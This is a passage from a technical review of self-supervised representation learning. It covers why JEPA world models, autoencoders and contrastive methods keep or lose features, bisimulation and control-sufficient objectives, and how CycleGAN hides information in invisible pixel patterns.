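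A second set of experiments varied the augmentation directly. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the heaviest artificial fog, a linear probe on VICReg's embedding was 43.5% accurate. Adding fog to the augmentations raised accuracy to 70.9%. Across 16 corruptions at five strengths, adding the matching corruption improved SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. Adding spatter didn't help, perhaps because the drops cover parts of the object. The theory assumes that the irrelevant variation and the important features lie in separate directions, so it does not apply when one hides the other.

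Labels made training much less sensitive to corruption. As fog or frost corruption grew stronger, a supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%. This fits the claim that labels let a network learn to ignore irrelevant variation that its augmentations don't cover, although the experiment did not vary the amount of data.

### Features that reconstruction learns late

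An autoencoder with enough capacity to encode the crack may still take a long time to learn it. In a linear autoencoder, the training signal for a feature is roughly proportional to its variance, so the signal is 400 times as strong for colour as for the crack. In natural photographs, too, broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance and fine detail for very little. Balestriero and LeCun found in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) that autoencoders learn the low-variance directions exponentially more slowly.

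They then tested how useful these late features are for recognising objects. They filtered the pictures in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, before training a classifier on them with labels. The classifier was 45% accurate when they kept only the high-variance directions that account for 90% of the pixel variance, but 55% accurate when they kept only low-variance directions that account for 20%. The conflict was much weaker for pictures without backgrounds, where most of the variance comes from the object itself.

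Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an encoder has learned useful features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, with identical settings except that one of each pair also received labels. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on new images while their classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The embedding had room for both the features used for reconstruction and those that identify objects, but training on pixel error alone did little to produce the latter. Among the 586 masked autoencoders that Ghandikota trained, accuracy varied by 55 to 65 percentage points between runs with nearly the same reconstruction error. Some of these runs included labels in the loss, with a positive or negative weight, so the range is probably smaller among masked autoencoders trained without labels.

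The choice of damage can shift training towards the neglected features, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding equal, independent noise to every pixel makes no difference to how well a linear denoising encoder serves any later task. When the noise variance s is the same for every feature, the reconstruction score g/√(g+s) still increases with the feature's variance g, so the features keep the same ranking.

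Masking is different because it does not affect all features equally. It also does not preserve the mean, so the simple score does not apply, but Balestriero and LeCun derive a separate solution for it. In their calculations, masking improved the match between reconstruction and classification for CIFAR-100, but for a set of digit images where the match was already good, any mask larger than one pixel made it worse. They also note that masking raised an autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. However, the best mask depends on the later task, which the developer may not know.

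### From linear encoders to deep networks

Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a sufficiently flexible encoder, their linear analysis is exact at the start of training with any decoder, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. This explains why deep autoencoders learn high-variance features first. But MAE has a deep decoder, so the theorem does not determine what the finished encoder keeps.

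MAE's features depend heavily on its decoder. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful features were not in the encoder's last layer. In an encoder with 32 layers, they appeared as early as layer 20. The researchers suspect that MAE's decoder was too small to reconstruct the pixels alone, so the encoder's later layers did part of the reconstruction. Increasing the decoder from 8 layers to 32 raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, measured by comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours in the embedding. With the original decoder, hiding blocks of four patches instead of single patches added 19 points, because the network could no longer fill small gaps by copying. Changing the mask alters the disturbance to each feature, as in the linear theory, but that theory has no counterpart to the decoder's depth.

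Pixio is a masked autoencoder trained with these changes on two billion web images. It was compared with a somewhat larger version of DINOv3, with both encoders frozen.

| Task | Pixio | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor depth error, linear model on top (lower is better) | 0.366 | 0.559 |
| Indoor depth error, larger model on top (lower is better) | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Segmentation of everyday scenes, linear model on top | 50.2 | 50.3 |
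| Average score on four robot-learning benchmarks | 78.4 | 75.3 |

DINOv3 was still better at classifying ImageNet pictures with a linear probe, although its training data included those pictures many times over. Pixio's results limit what we can conclude from the linear theory and the smaller experiments. With the right masking, decoder and data, pixel prediction can produce strong features for perception, including features that a linear model can use. Pixio did better on depth and DINOv3 did better on object classes, so neither objective is better for every use.

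How well predicting the raw input works also depends on the type of data. Van Assel and colleagues argue that it works well for language because words already carry meaning, so most of the variation in the data is variation people care about. In photographs, much of the variation comes from texture and lighting.

Video provides a closer parallel to the hairline crack. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen encoders of the same size on 1,992 clips in which people pretended to do something, such as picking up an object, or failed to do it. Often the only clue was that a hand never touched the object, a difference of very few pixels. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 identified almost every kind of pretence better than VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels. Their advantage was largest where contact was the main clue. The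 models learned from different videos, but an earlier V-JEPA trained on about a tenth as much data performed almost as well as V-JEPA 2, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The V-JEPA encoders also lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise, blur or snow to the test videos. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) reports that visual disturbances changed JEPA embeddings less than those of an autoencoder. But a stable embedding is not necessarily useful. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested VideoPrism, whose training combines contrastive learning with masked prediction. When they removed many patches from each video, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, yet it named the action correctly in only 2.7% of the clips, compared with 46.1% for V-JEPA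 2.1.

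## Predicting the next observation: slow, predictable and controllable features

A robot or a game-playing agent sees its surroundings as a sequence, so the next observation serves as a natural second view of the current one. A JEPA trained on such sequences predicts the embedding of the next observation. If the predictor also receives the agent's actions, the agent can plan by predicting where each possible series of actions would lead and picking the one that ends nearest to a goal. Researchers call such a system a world model. The agent can plan only around the features that the encoder preserves, and which features it preserves depends on how they change over time.

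### The encoder produces its own target

Write Xₜ for the observation at time t, f for the encoder and g for the predictor. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give the JEPA loss as

E‖g(f(Xₜ)) − f(Xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(f(Xₜ)).

The first term is the average squared prediction error. The second is a regulariser R, which penalises collapse, multiplied by a positive weight λ.

When a model predicts the encoding of the next observation, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, whereas in reconstruction the data determine the target. Training can therefore reduce the error either by improving the predictor or by changing the encoder so that there is less to predict. Suppose thousands of fixed cameras film different road junctions. Pedestrians are hard to predict, so an encoder that records them will cause errors however good the predictor becomes, while one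 that records only the buildings will cause almost none.

The regulariser does not prevent this. VICReg penalises coordinates that vary too little or are correlated with each other. SIGReg, a recent regulariser, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalises any direction in which the values do not follow a bell curve. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), which introduced SIGReg, criticises older safeguards against collapse, such as negative examples and slowly updated copies of the encoder, because, for example, some permit degenerate solutions and some are sensitive to their settings. But even preventing collapse perfectly would not determine which features the embeddings represent. Both regularisers constrain only how the embeddings spread out, and the buildings at different junctions vary enough to satisfy either.

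### A moving dot and a fixed background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this with videos of a dot moving around a square. Each video had 17 frames, and the predictor received the dot's displacement at every step. The background, either random noise or a photograph, changed every frame in one condition and only between videos in the other. After training, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the dot's position from the embeddings.

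JEPA encoders located the dot well when the background noise changed, and they needed less tuning than reconstruction did. They failed when the noise was fixed, although reconstruction still worked unless the noise was very bright. Replacing the noise with a second, motionless dot caused a similar drop in performance.

The paper explains the failure with an encoder that copies the brightness of D background pixels and ignores the dot. The background stays fixed within each video, so the next embedding equals the current one, and a predictor that returns its input unchanged makes no error. The background differs between videos, so every coordinate varies enough to satisfy VICReg's variance term. These pixels are independent noise, so the coordinates are uncorrelated. Every term of the loss is then zero, and no encoder that tracks the dot can do better. This solution also minimises InfoNCE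 when there are very many negatives.

Sobal and colleagues call this a focus on slow features, which change little from one step to the next. It resembles Luthra and colleagues' ranking by stability, with the next frame as the second view. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dash-cam videos might learn the cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other drivers. This is a conjecture based on a toy dataset, but similar failures occurred in richer scenes in the 2026 experiments below.

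### Noisy features in deep linear encoders

A feature can also be hard to predict because it is noisy. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how JEPA and masked reconstruction treat noise when the encoder is a stack of L linear layers. Each feature has two parameters. Its covariance λ (unrelated to the λ that weights the loss) measures how strongly its values in the two views vary together. Its regression coefficient ρ is λ divided by the feature's variance in the first view. If the views share a feature of variance g and each adds independent noise of variance s, then ρ is g/(g+s), which is the joint-embedding score from Van Assel and colleagues' analysis.

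Let w be the strength with which the encoder represents a feature. During training, w changes at the rate

- w^(3−1/L) λ − w³λ/ρ for JEPA
- w^(2−1/L) λ − w³λ/ρ for reconstruction.

Setting each rate to zero gives the final strength, which is ρᴸ for JEPA and ρ^(L/(L+1)) for reconstruction. With five layers, for example, a JEPA represents a feature with ρ = 0.9 at a strength of 0.59 and one with ρ = 0.5 at 0.03. Under reconstruction, the strengths are 0.92 and 0.56. The gap is larger for the JEPA because each added layer multiplies its strength by ρ again.

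The two objectives also learn features in different orders. Under reconstruction, how long a feature takes to learn depends almost entirely on λ. Under JEPA, it also depends on ρ, increasingly so in deeper encoders. When Littwin and colleagues simulated features whose λ rose as their ρ fell, reconstruction learned those with the highest λ first and JEPA learned them in the opposite order. With limited training, the two could learn almost entirely different features.

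This is useful if the noisy features are unimportant, as with speckle in an ultrasound image. But the analysis assumes linear networks, special initial weights, and features that each predict only themselves, and the last assumption matters a great deal.

### Pong and the two-ball world model

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, looked for lost features in three simple games. In their version of Pong, the agent controls both bats, the ball moves quickly and the score changes slowly. They trained LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA world model that uses SIGReg, then tried to recover each feature with a nonlinear probe. The table gives the probe's squared error, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

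| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

After training with default settings, LeWM's embedding retained the score but not the ball or bats. The same probe could recover all three from an untrained network, so training removed the information about the ball and bats. Lack of room is not an obvious explanation, because the embedding had 192 numbers and the game's state, excluding speeds, has only six. The loss resembles feature suppression in contrastive training, where a network learns easy features at the expense of others. Here, the features that change slowly are the easy ones.

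Tuning repaired most of the damage in Pong, although the tuned encoder still represented the ball slightly worse than the untrained one did. It did not help much in the other two games. In one, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the tuned encoder had errors of 0.99 for the cactus and 0.75 for the dinosaur. With the default settings, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then climbed back to 1.0. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed this rise.

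The inverse-dynamics encoder was trained to predict which action the agent took between two frames. It kept only the bats, which the agent controls. MotionJEPA subtracts each frame from the next, encodes the difference image, and trains a network to predict that encoding from the two frames' embeddings. This requires the embeddings to preserve whatever moved. On four control tasks with a fixed wood-grain background, plans made with LeWM succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 81.8% for MotionJEPA and 86.4% for MotionJEPA combined with inverse dynamics.

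Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, found a failure that slowness does not explain. In their task, an agent has to push a red ball to a target without hitting a white one. The white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while the red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The distance between two scenes in LeWM's embedding had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the distance between the white ball's positions, but −0.01 with the distance between the red ball's positions. The embeddings were well spread out, so they had not collapsed.

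Plans made with this encoder succeeded 1.1% of the time, even for targets only four steps away. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network during training to predict the balls' positions from the embedding. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43, the one for the white ball fell to 0.33, and the success rate rose to 92.4%. The red ball's position might have had a small effect on the original embedding rather than none, but either way a planner that chooses actions by distance to the goal's embedding could make little use of it.

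### Controllable features and relevant features

The features lost in these games were at least partly predictable, unlike Pendharkar's random bit, which the JEPA encoder lost even though the bit determined the rewarded action. The full experiment separately varies whether the agent's actions change the bit and whether the bit affects the reward. Of the four resulting cases, the encoder lost the bit in the one where the agent could not control it but needed to know it.

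A third setting is the probability that an uncontrollable bit keeps its value from one step to the next. At 0.5 the bit is a fair coin toss at every step, and at 1.0 it never changes. The bit's effect on the reward stays the same, so this setting changes how predictable the bit is without changing its relevance. In a second set of images, the probe's accuracy on JEPA embeddings rose from 0.61 to 1.00 as the probability went from 0.5 to 1.0. With reconstruction, the probe's accuracy was 1.00 at both probabilities.

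Pendharkar compared six objectives with the same encoder architecture. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the bit, where chance is 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA whose predictor receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
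| JEPA with a controllability term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, mostly correct actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| JEPA with rewards | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction always kept the bit, even when it was useless. JEPA with rewards, which also learned from reward labels, kept it exactly when it was relevant. The controllability term was unstable, and its score of 0.67 averages one run at 1.00 and two near chance. Inverse dynamics kept the uncontrollable bit only because the recorded actions were mostly the rewarded ones, so they revealed the bit. With random actions, inverse dynamics scored 0.52.

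According to Pendharkar's explanation, every objective should keep a feature that is both controllable and relevant, but the first column shows that two of the JEPA variants lost it. This makes sense for plain JEPA, because its predictor does not receive the actions and so cannot predict a bit that random actions keep changing. The second variant's predictor did receive the actions and could in principle have predicted the bit perfectly, so unpredictability is not the only reason these encoders lost features.

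The remedy needed few labels. Adding rewards to 1% of the 20,000 training transitions gave a probe accuracy of 0.72, 2% gave 0.77, and 5% gave 1.00. The version with rewards scored 1.00 at every tested embedding width up to 512 and 0.91 at 1,024, whereas widening the embedding had barely helped plain JEPA. The reward here depended entirely on one bit, which is about as easy as a target can be, so subtler preferences would probably need more labels. Pendharkar makes no claim about large pretrained models or how often such features occur in natural data.

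### Choosing features as a set

A real traffic light differs from Pendharkar's bit because it affects what happens next in the scene. Even if the next colour is unpredictable, the current one helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will set off. Levy and colleagues argue that accounts based on single features leave this out. Their alternative, predictive closure, compares whole sets of features.

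Let Yₜ(S) be the values at time t of all the features in a set S. Levy and colleagues call S feasible if some encoder can represent it and its entropy exactly matches the amount that the regulariser imposes on the embedding. Their result is that an ideally trained encoder represents the feasible set with the largest

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)),

the mutual information between the set's current values and its own next values.

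In the proof, the regulariser fixes the distribution of the embeddings and therefore their entropy H. The mutual information between successive embeddings is H minus the remaining uncertainty about the next embedding given the current one. If the prediction errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction, a smaller squared error always means less remaining uncertainty, so minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the mutual information. This mutual information equals the expression above because an embedding and the full set of features readable from it determine each other. Without the Gaussian assumption, minimising the loss only maximises a lower bound on the mutual information.

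Suppose an embedding can hold two bits, and the scene has four one-bit features. A traffic light L is red or green at random at each step. A cyclist C rides at the next step if the light is green now and stops if it is red. Two unrelated features, a shop sign A and a street lamp B, each keep their state about 85% of the time, so the current state of each gives 0.4 bits of information about its next one.

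Neither L nor C predicts its own next value. The light's next colour is independent of its current one. The cyclist's next state depends on the current light, which is independent of whether the cyclist is riding now. Ranking features individually would therefore keep A and B, but predictive closure leads to a different choice.

| Features kept | Uncertain even given the whole scene (bits) | Uncertain because of an omitted feature (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
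|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sign and lamp | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cyclist and sign | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Light and sign | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The light and the cyclist together score 1 bit, because the current light fully determines the cyclist's next state. In each row, the mutual information is 2 bits minus two kinds of uncertainty, which Levy and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty and predictive leakage. Including the light adds 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, since nobody can predict its next colour, but removes 1 bit of predictive leakage if the cyclist is also in the set.

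This advantage depends on the cyclist almost always doing what the light requires. If the cyclist did the opposite more than about 3% of the time, the first pair would score below 0.8 bits and the encoder would do better to keep the sign and the lamp.

This account agrees with Pendharkar's result. The random bit affected the reward, but the images did not show the reward and training did not use it. Representing the bit therefore meant having to predict its random next value, without making anything else easier to predict. If a lamp in the picture had lit up after every correct action, a predictor that received the action would have needed the bit to predict the lamp. Training would then have somewhat favored keeping both the bit and the lamp, although the encoder might still have dropped them in favor of the fully predictable background.

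It also suggests why wider embeddings did not help. Levy and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which a small fixed pattern took over most of an embedding, and point out that even the finest details of such a pattern are perfectly predictable. Pendharkar's steadily moving background could likewise have supplied enough predictable detail to fill a wider embedding. The same explanation fits Sobal and colleagues' fixed noise and the slowly changing score in Pong, though what counts as slow depends on the time between observations.

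### Experiments with traffic lights and image pairs

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, with an embedding of only three numbers so that the features had to compete. In the first experiment, each frame contained two photographs and a small light. At every step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q, the light's colour determined which one; otherwise the choice was random. As q rose from 0 to 1, a probe read the light's colour more accurately from the embedding, even though the light's next colour was always random.

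The second experiment used two pairs of photographs, A/B and C/D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied to its partner's position at the next step. The researchers changed only the probability that C would be copied to D's position, from 0.60 to 1. This raised the average copying probability within C/D from 0.75 to 0.95, while the average within A/B stayed at 0.80. In all three runs, the encoder represented A/B better when C's probability was 0.60 and C/D better when it was 1, losing information about A and B although nothing about them had changed.

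A set can also be too large for the encoder to represent well. When Levy and colleagues enlarged the C/D group from 2 to 16 photographs, keeping the copying equally predictable, the encoder represented the group less and less well. At 16 photographs, it represented A/B better than C/D in all three runs, though with a weaker regulariser this reversal happened in only one of three.

These results suggest ways to steer an encoder. In one test, with a single run for each setting, a decoder had to rebuild a coarse version of C from the embedding. When this extra loss had a large enough weight, a probe detected D almost as accurately as C, although no loss targeted D. Accuracy on A and B fell. A developer could use this approach when the wanted feature is hard to measure but a related one is easy. For example, a loss on an object's speed might also strengthen the encoding of its position, because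 speed helps to predict position.

In the other test, the predictor received C as an extra input. The encoder then represented D better when C was copied to D's position at least 75% of the time, and worse when it was copied 60% of the time. It also represented A better and B worse, which the theory does not explain because it assigns a value only to A and B as a pair. Anyone who steers an encoder this way would have to check all the features they need, including those they did not target.

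Levy and colleagues suggest that an agent's actions might serve as the same kind of extra input and favour features the agent affects. They did not test real actions, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. Pendharkar's JEPA lost controllable bits even when its predictor received the actions, and the world model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment neglected the ball the agent controlled. One possible reason is that giving the predictor the action makes a controllable feature only as easy to predict as features that were already predictable, and those may fill the embedding first.

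The experiments show the direction of each effect in tiny embeddings of artificial sequences. We don't yet know how large the effects are in big encoders trained on natural video, or how closely ordinary training approaches the theorem's ideal encoder. Predictive closure is good evidence that an unpredictable feature can survive, but a developer could not use it to predict whether a particular video encoder has kept traffic lights.

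### Which objectives suffice for control

A related body of theory starts from what the agent needs. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation sufficient if it never gives two states the same embedding when some action has a different value in each. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally, with later rewards counting for less. An objective is sufficient if every representation that maximises it is. Write Z for the embedding and A for the action. The paper compares three objectives:

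- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), measures how well the current embedding and action predict the next embedding.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), measures how well two embeddings reveal the action taken between them.

Only forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. An embedding that is as informative as possible about future states, given the actions, is also as informative as possible about future rewards.

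In a world with four states, an encoder can maximize state-only information and still lose a distinction the agent needs. From state 0, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. From state 3, the two actions are swapped. States 1 and 2 lead back to 0 or 3. If the agent acts at random, states 0 and 3 have identical futures, so an encoder can merge them without lowering its score, which is the representation's entropy minus the uncertainty left about its next value. When all four states are equally common, the full representation has 2 bits of entropy and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, while the merged one has 1.5 bits and leaves 0.5, so both score 1 bit. But if only state 2 gives a reward, the agent needs different actions in states 0 and 3, and with the merged representation it earns half of the best possible reward.

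An encoder trained on inverse information can merge two states that need different actions if their next states always reveal which action the agent took. Suppose the first action leads to the reward from state 0 and the second leads to it from state 1. If all the next states are distinct, the encoder can identify every action without distinguishing state 0 from state 1. Training it to predict the immediate reward as well does not help if the two states have the same immediate reward.

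Rakelly and colleagues confirmed both failures in a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 randomly chosen moves, froze them, and then trained agents on the embeddings. Encoders trained with inverse information represented the fruit's position poorly, because the agent doesn't control the fruit, and the agents using them learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state doesn't help predict its later state when the actions are unknown. A probe on the state-only embedding could identify the gripper's state only at about chance level. Forward information worked in both versions.

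A car's encoder trained on inverse information might omit the colour of a traffic light because the car cannot change it. The same concern applies to empowerment, an objective that trains an agent to maximise its influence over its environment. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that the resulting representations ignore features that are irrelevant to control. In the paper's example, a robot in a maze ignores a randomly changing light on the wall. That light is only a distraction for the robot, but a traffic light matters to a car even though the car has no influence over it.

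The guarantee for forward information does not cover Pendharkar's result for a JEPA whose predictor received the actions. The theorem applies to rewards that depend only on the state, whereas Pendharkar's reward depended on whether the action matched the bit. That reward would be covered if the next state recorded the match, because the bit would then help to predict that record. The theorem also assumes that the encoder reaches the maximum and has unlimited capacity. A JEPA's regulariser fixes the entropy of the embedding, so encoding one feature leaves less room for others, and relevant ones can be left out.

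### Bisimulation

None of the reward-free objectives contains any information about which features matter to the person who sets the reward. Bisimulation supplies it by defining the distance between two states through their rewards, now and later. A standard form of the metric is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γW(s, s′, a) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and the discount γ is between 0 and 1. W uses d itself to measure how far apart the two states' possible next states are after action a. Two states are at distance zero if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to futures that are also at distance zero.

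When two states in Pendharkar's images differ only in the random bit, one action earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so the reward gap is 1. The bit's next value is random in either case, so the second term is zero and the distance is 1. If the bit did not affect the reward, the distance would be 0. A representation that matches this metric must therefore keep the bit when it affects the reward, but can drop it otherwise. In a single run, Pendharkar measured how far apart trained encoders placed the two values of the bit, in units of the embedding's own spread. The separation was 0.105 for JEPA and about 2.0 for both reconstruction and a network trained on labels.

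The maximum over actions matters in this example. If the metric compared only the average reward under a fixed way of acting, the distance between the two values of the bit would be zero for random actions, which earn 0.5 with either value, and for perfect actions, which earn 1. Yet the agent has to know the bit to act perfectly. The second term also matters because it separates states that have the same immediate reward but need different actions. Inverse information failed to separate such states, even with reward prediction added.

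Pendharkar reports that DBC, a 2020 method that trains an encoder so that distances between embeddings match a bisimulation metric, was much less sensitive to distractors than reconstruction or contrastive learning. But somebody has to supply the reward before the encoder learns. If the reward is for keeping a cup full, nothing in the training pushes the encoder to preserve the cup's colour, so the encoder may be useless to an owner who later cares about colour. A reconstruction or forward-information objective might have preserved the colour.

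*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* analyzes a JEPA that also learns to predict a label from its embedding in a deterministic environment. It proves that if training brings the errors in predicting the label and the next embedding to zero, any two observations with different labels or different dynamics must get different embeddings. The label could be the reward, as in Pendharkar's experiment, or the positions of the balls, as in Zhu and colleagues'. The theorem does not cover a traffic light that changes at random, because no predictor could bring the error to zero if the embedding kept the light's state.

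## Cycle-consistency: hidden information and ambiguous matches

Bisimulation preserves a feature only if the reward already depends on it. Cycle-consistency can preserve a feature such as a cup's colour without a reward, because a translator that discards the colour can't restore it when translating back. However, the translation may encode the colour in a form that people can't see, or attach it to the wrong cup.

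### How CycleGAN works

CycleGAN, the image translator that Zhu and colleagues introduced, learns from two unmatched collections, X and Y. Suppose X contains aerial photographs and Y contains street maps. One network, G, translates photographs into maps, and another, F, translates maps into photographs. Each collection also has a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from translated ones. A training step goes as follows:

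1. G turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and F turns a real map y into a photograph F(y).
2. The discriminators judge whether these pictures are real. A translator's adversarial loss is high if its output is easy to recognise as a translation.
3. F translates G(x) back into a photograph, and G translates F(y) back into a map. The cycle loss is E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖, where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences between pixels.
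4. The program updates the translators to lower the adversarial losses plus ten times the cycle loss, and updates the discriminators to make them more accurate.

The adversarial loss constrains the outputs only as a collection. If G turned every photograph into a realistic map of some other town, no discriminator could detect the error. Zhu and colleagues tested the losses separately and together on street photographs and label maps, which colour every pixel by what it shows. With the adversarial loss alone, the translator produced the same label map for every photograph. The overlap with the true regions, out of 100, was 7 for the adversarial loss alone, 2 for the cycle loss alone and 16 for both. A network trained on matched pairs scored 32.

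### Photographs hidden inside maps

One street map fits many aerial photographs, which might differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. F should therefore be unable to recover the original photograph from the map. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps and found that F could recover it. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. G drew the roof as plain grey, yet F reproduced the dots precisely.

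When the researchers boosted the local contrast, they saw a fine pattern in the generated map's seemingly plain grey that real maps lacked. Such a pattern could store 768 bits in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels without any visible change. The patch has 768 colour values, each on a scale of 256 levels, and each value can store one bit by being either raised one level or left alone.

To find out how G encoded the photograph, Chu and colleagues corrupted the map before passing it to F. Random noise with a standard deviation of only three levels changed F's output almost as much as any stronger noise, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in a high-frequency signal, meaning tiny differences between neighbouring pixels.

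They also added a tree to a grass field in one copy of a photograph and to a different spot in another copy, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, F drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depends on the rest of the picture.

This resembles an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network give a chosen wrong output. Chu and colleagues picked an arbitrary map y and an unrelated photograph x*, then adjusted the map by gradient descent to reduce ‖F(y) − x*‖. An invisible change was enough to make F output the chosen photograph. The cycle loss ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ has the same form, with G supplying the altered map, so training G amounts to training a generator of adversarial examples. Training also updates F to lower this loss, and the change needed to control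 F's output shrank as training went on.

The dots on the roof are like the fullness of the cup in the toy embedding. They can be recovered, but they are so small that they would barely affect a comparison of two maps. Ordinary image compression removes them.

### Attempts to prevent the hiding

One remedy is to damage the translated picture during training so that a hidden signal can't survive the translation back. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *StegoGAN* that adding a little noise to every pixel is usually enough.

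Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, had less success with other kinds of damage. They studied StarGAN, a network that edits portraits and uses a cycle loss to keep the rest of the face unchanged. When StarGAN added glasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but nearly all of them came back when it removed the glasses. The researchers tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited portraits during training, but the network still satisfied the cycle loss without drawing the fine detail. They give no figures for this. Flips and rotations move a hidden signal without erasing it, which may partly explain the result, though blurring should weaken the signal.

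The hidden signal also interfered with later edits. When the researchers tried to apply a different change to an already edited portrait, StarGAN tended to return the original face instead. They solved this by passing the fine detail of the input directly to the last layers of the network and adding a discriminator that checks the fine detail of the output. This suits portraits, because the edited face should have the same wrinkles as the original, but it would not suit maps, which should not show dots on roofs.

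StegoGAN is designed for features with no counterpart in the other collection, such as the place names printed on a map. During training, the model translates a real map into a photograph and back. A small network scores the model's internal features of the map by how poorly they match anything in photographs. The high-scoring features bypass the photograph and go to the part of the model that rebuilds the map, while noise added to the photograph destroys any copy hidden there. When the model translates a real photograph into a map, it also receives these features from a real map, so its output can pass the discriminator without invented names. After training, the model no longer receives these features and draws maps without names.

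Wu and colleagues tested this on 900 aerial images paired with maps without place names. StegoGAN came within five colour levels of the true map on 74.8% of pixels, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. In another test, the training photographs showed no highways, but some of the training maps did. As the share of maps with highways grew, the competing methods drew more false highways, while StegoGAN drew none.

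The developer still influences what counts as having no counterpart, by setting how strongly StegoGAN penalises the amount of information that bypasses the photograph and by choosing which layer's features the model uses. The model also treated rivers and highways as having no counterpart when it used features from early layers, but not when it used features from deeper layers.

### Invented and missing tumours

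A model that translates between types of brain scan can add false tumours, which could lead to the wrong treatment. Wu and colleagues trained models to translate between two types of MRI scan. All the source scans were of healthy brains, but 60% of the target scans showed tumours. A translator that matched the target collection perfectly would therefore have to draw tumours in 60% of its outputs. The cycle loss does not prevent this, because the return translator can erase the tumours.

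The researchers then ran an automatic tumour detector on translations of 335 healthy scans. It flagged 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels in CycleGAN's output and 1.1 in StegoGAN's. The next-best method's rate was 15.1. Some of the flagged pixels may be detector errors, but these are unlikely to explain the twentyfold difference between CycleGAN and StegoGAN.

The same losses could also make real tumours disappear. If tumours were common in the source scans and absent from the target scans, the adversarial loss would penalise any translation that showed one. The translator could lower its loss by removing the tumour and leaving a faint signal from which to restore it. CycleGAN does this with place names when it turns maps into photographs. The reconstructed scan would look perfect, but a doctor who saw only the translated scan would miss the tumour. This is a prediction from how the losses work,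 since the StegoGAN experiment measured only tumours that the translator added.

### Why the losses allow swapped classes

Even when every item has exactly one counterpart, the losses may not determine which one it is. Suppose G and F satisfy all the losses perfectly. Let π be an invertible map from Y to itself that leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the whole collection still has the same pictures in the same proportions. Define new translators G′(x) = π(G(x)) and F′(y) = F(π⁻¹(y)).

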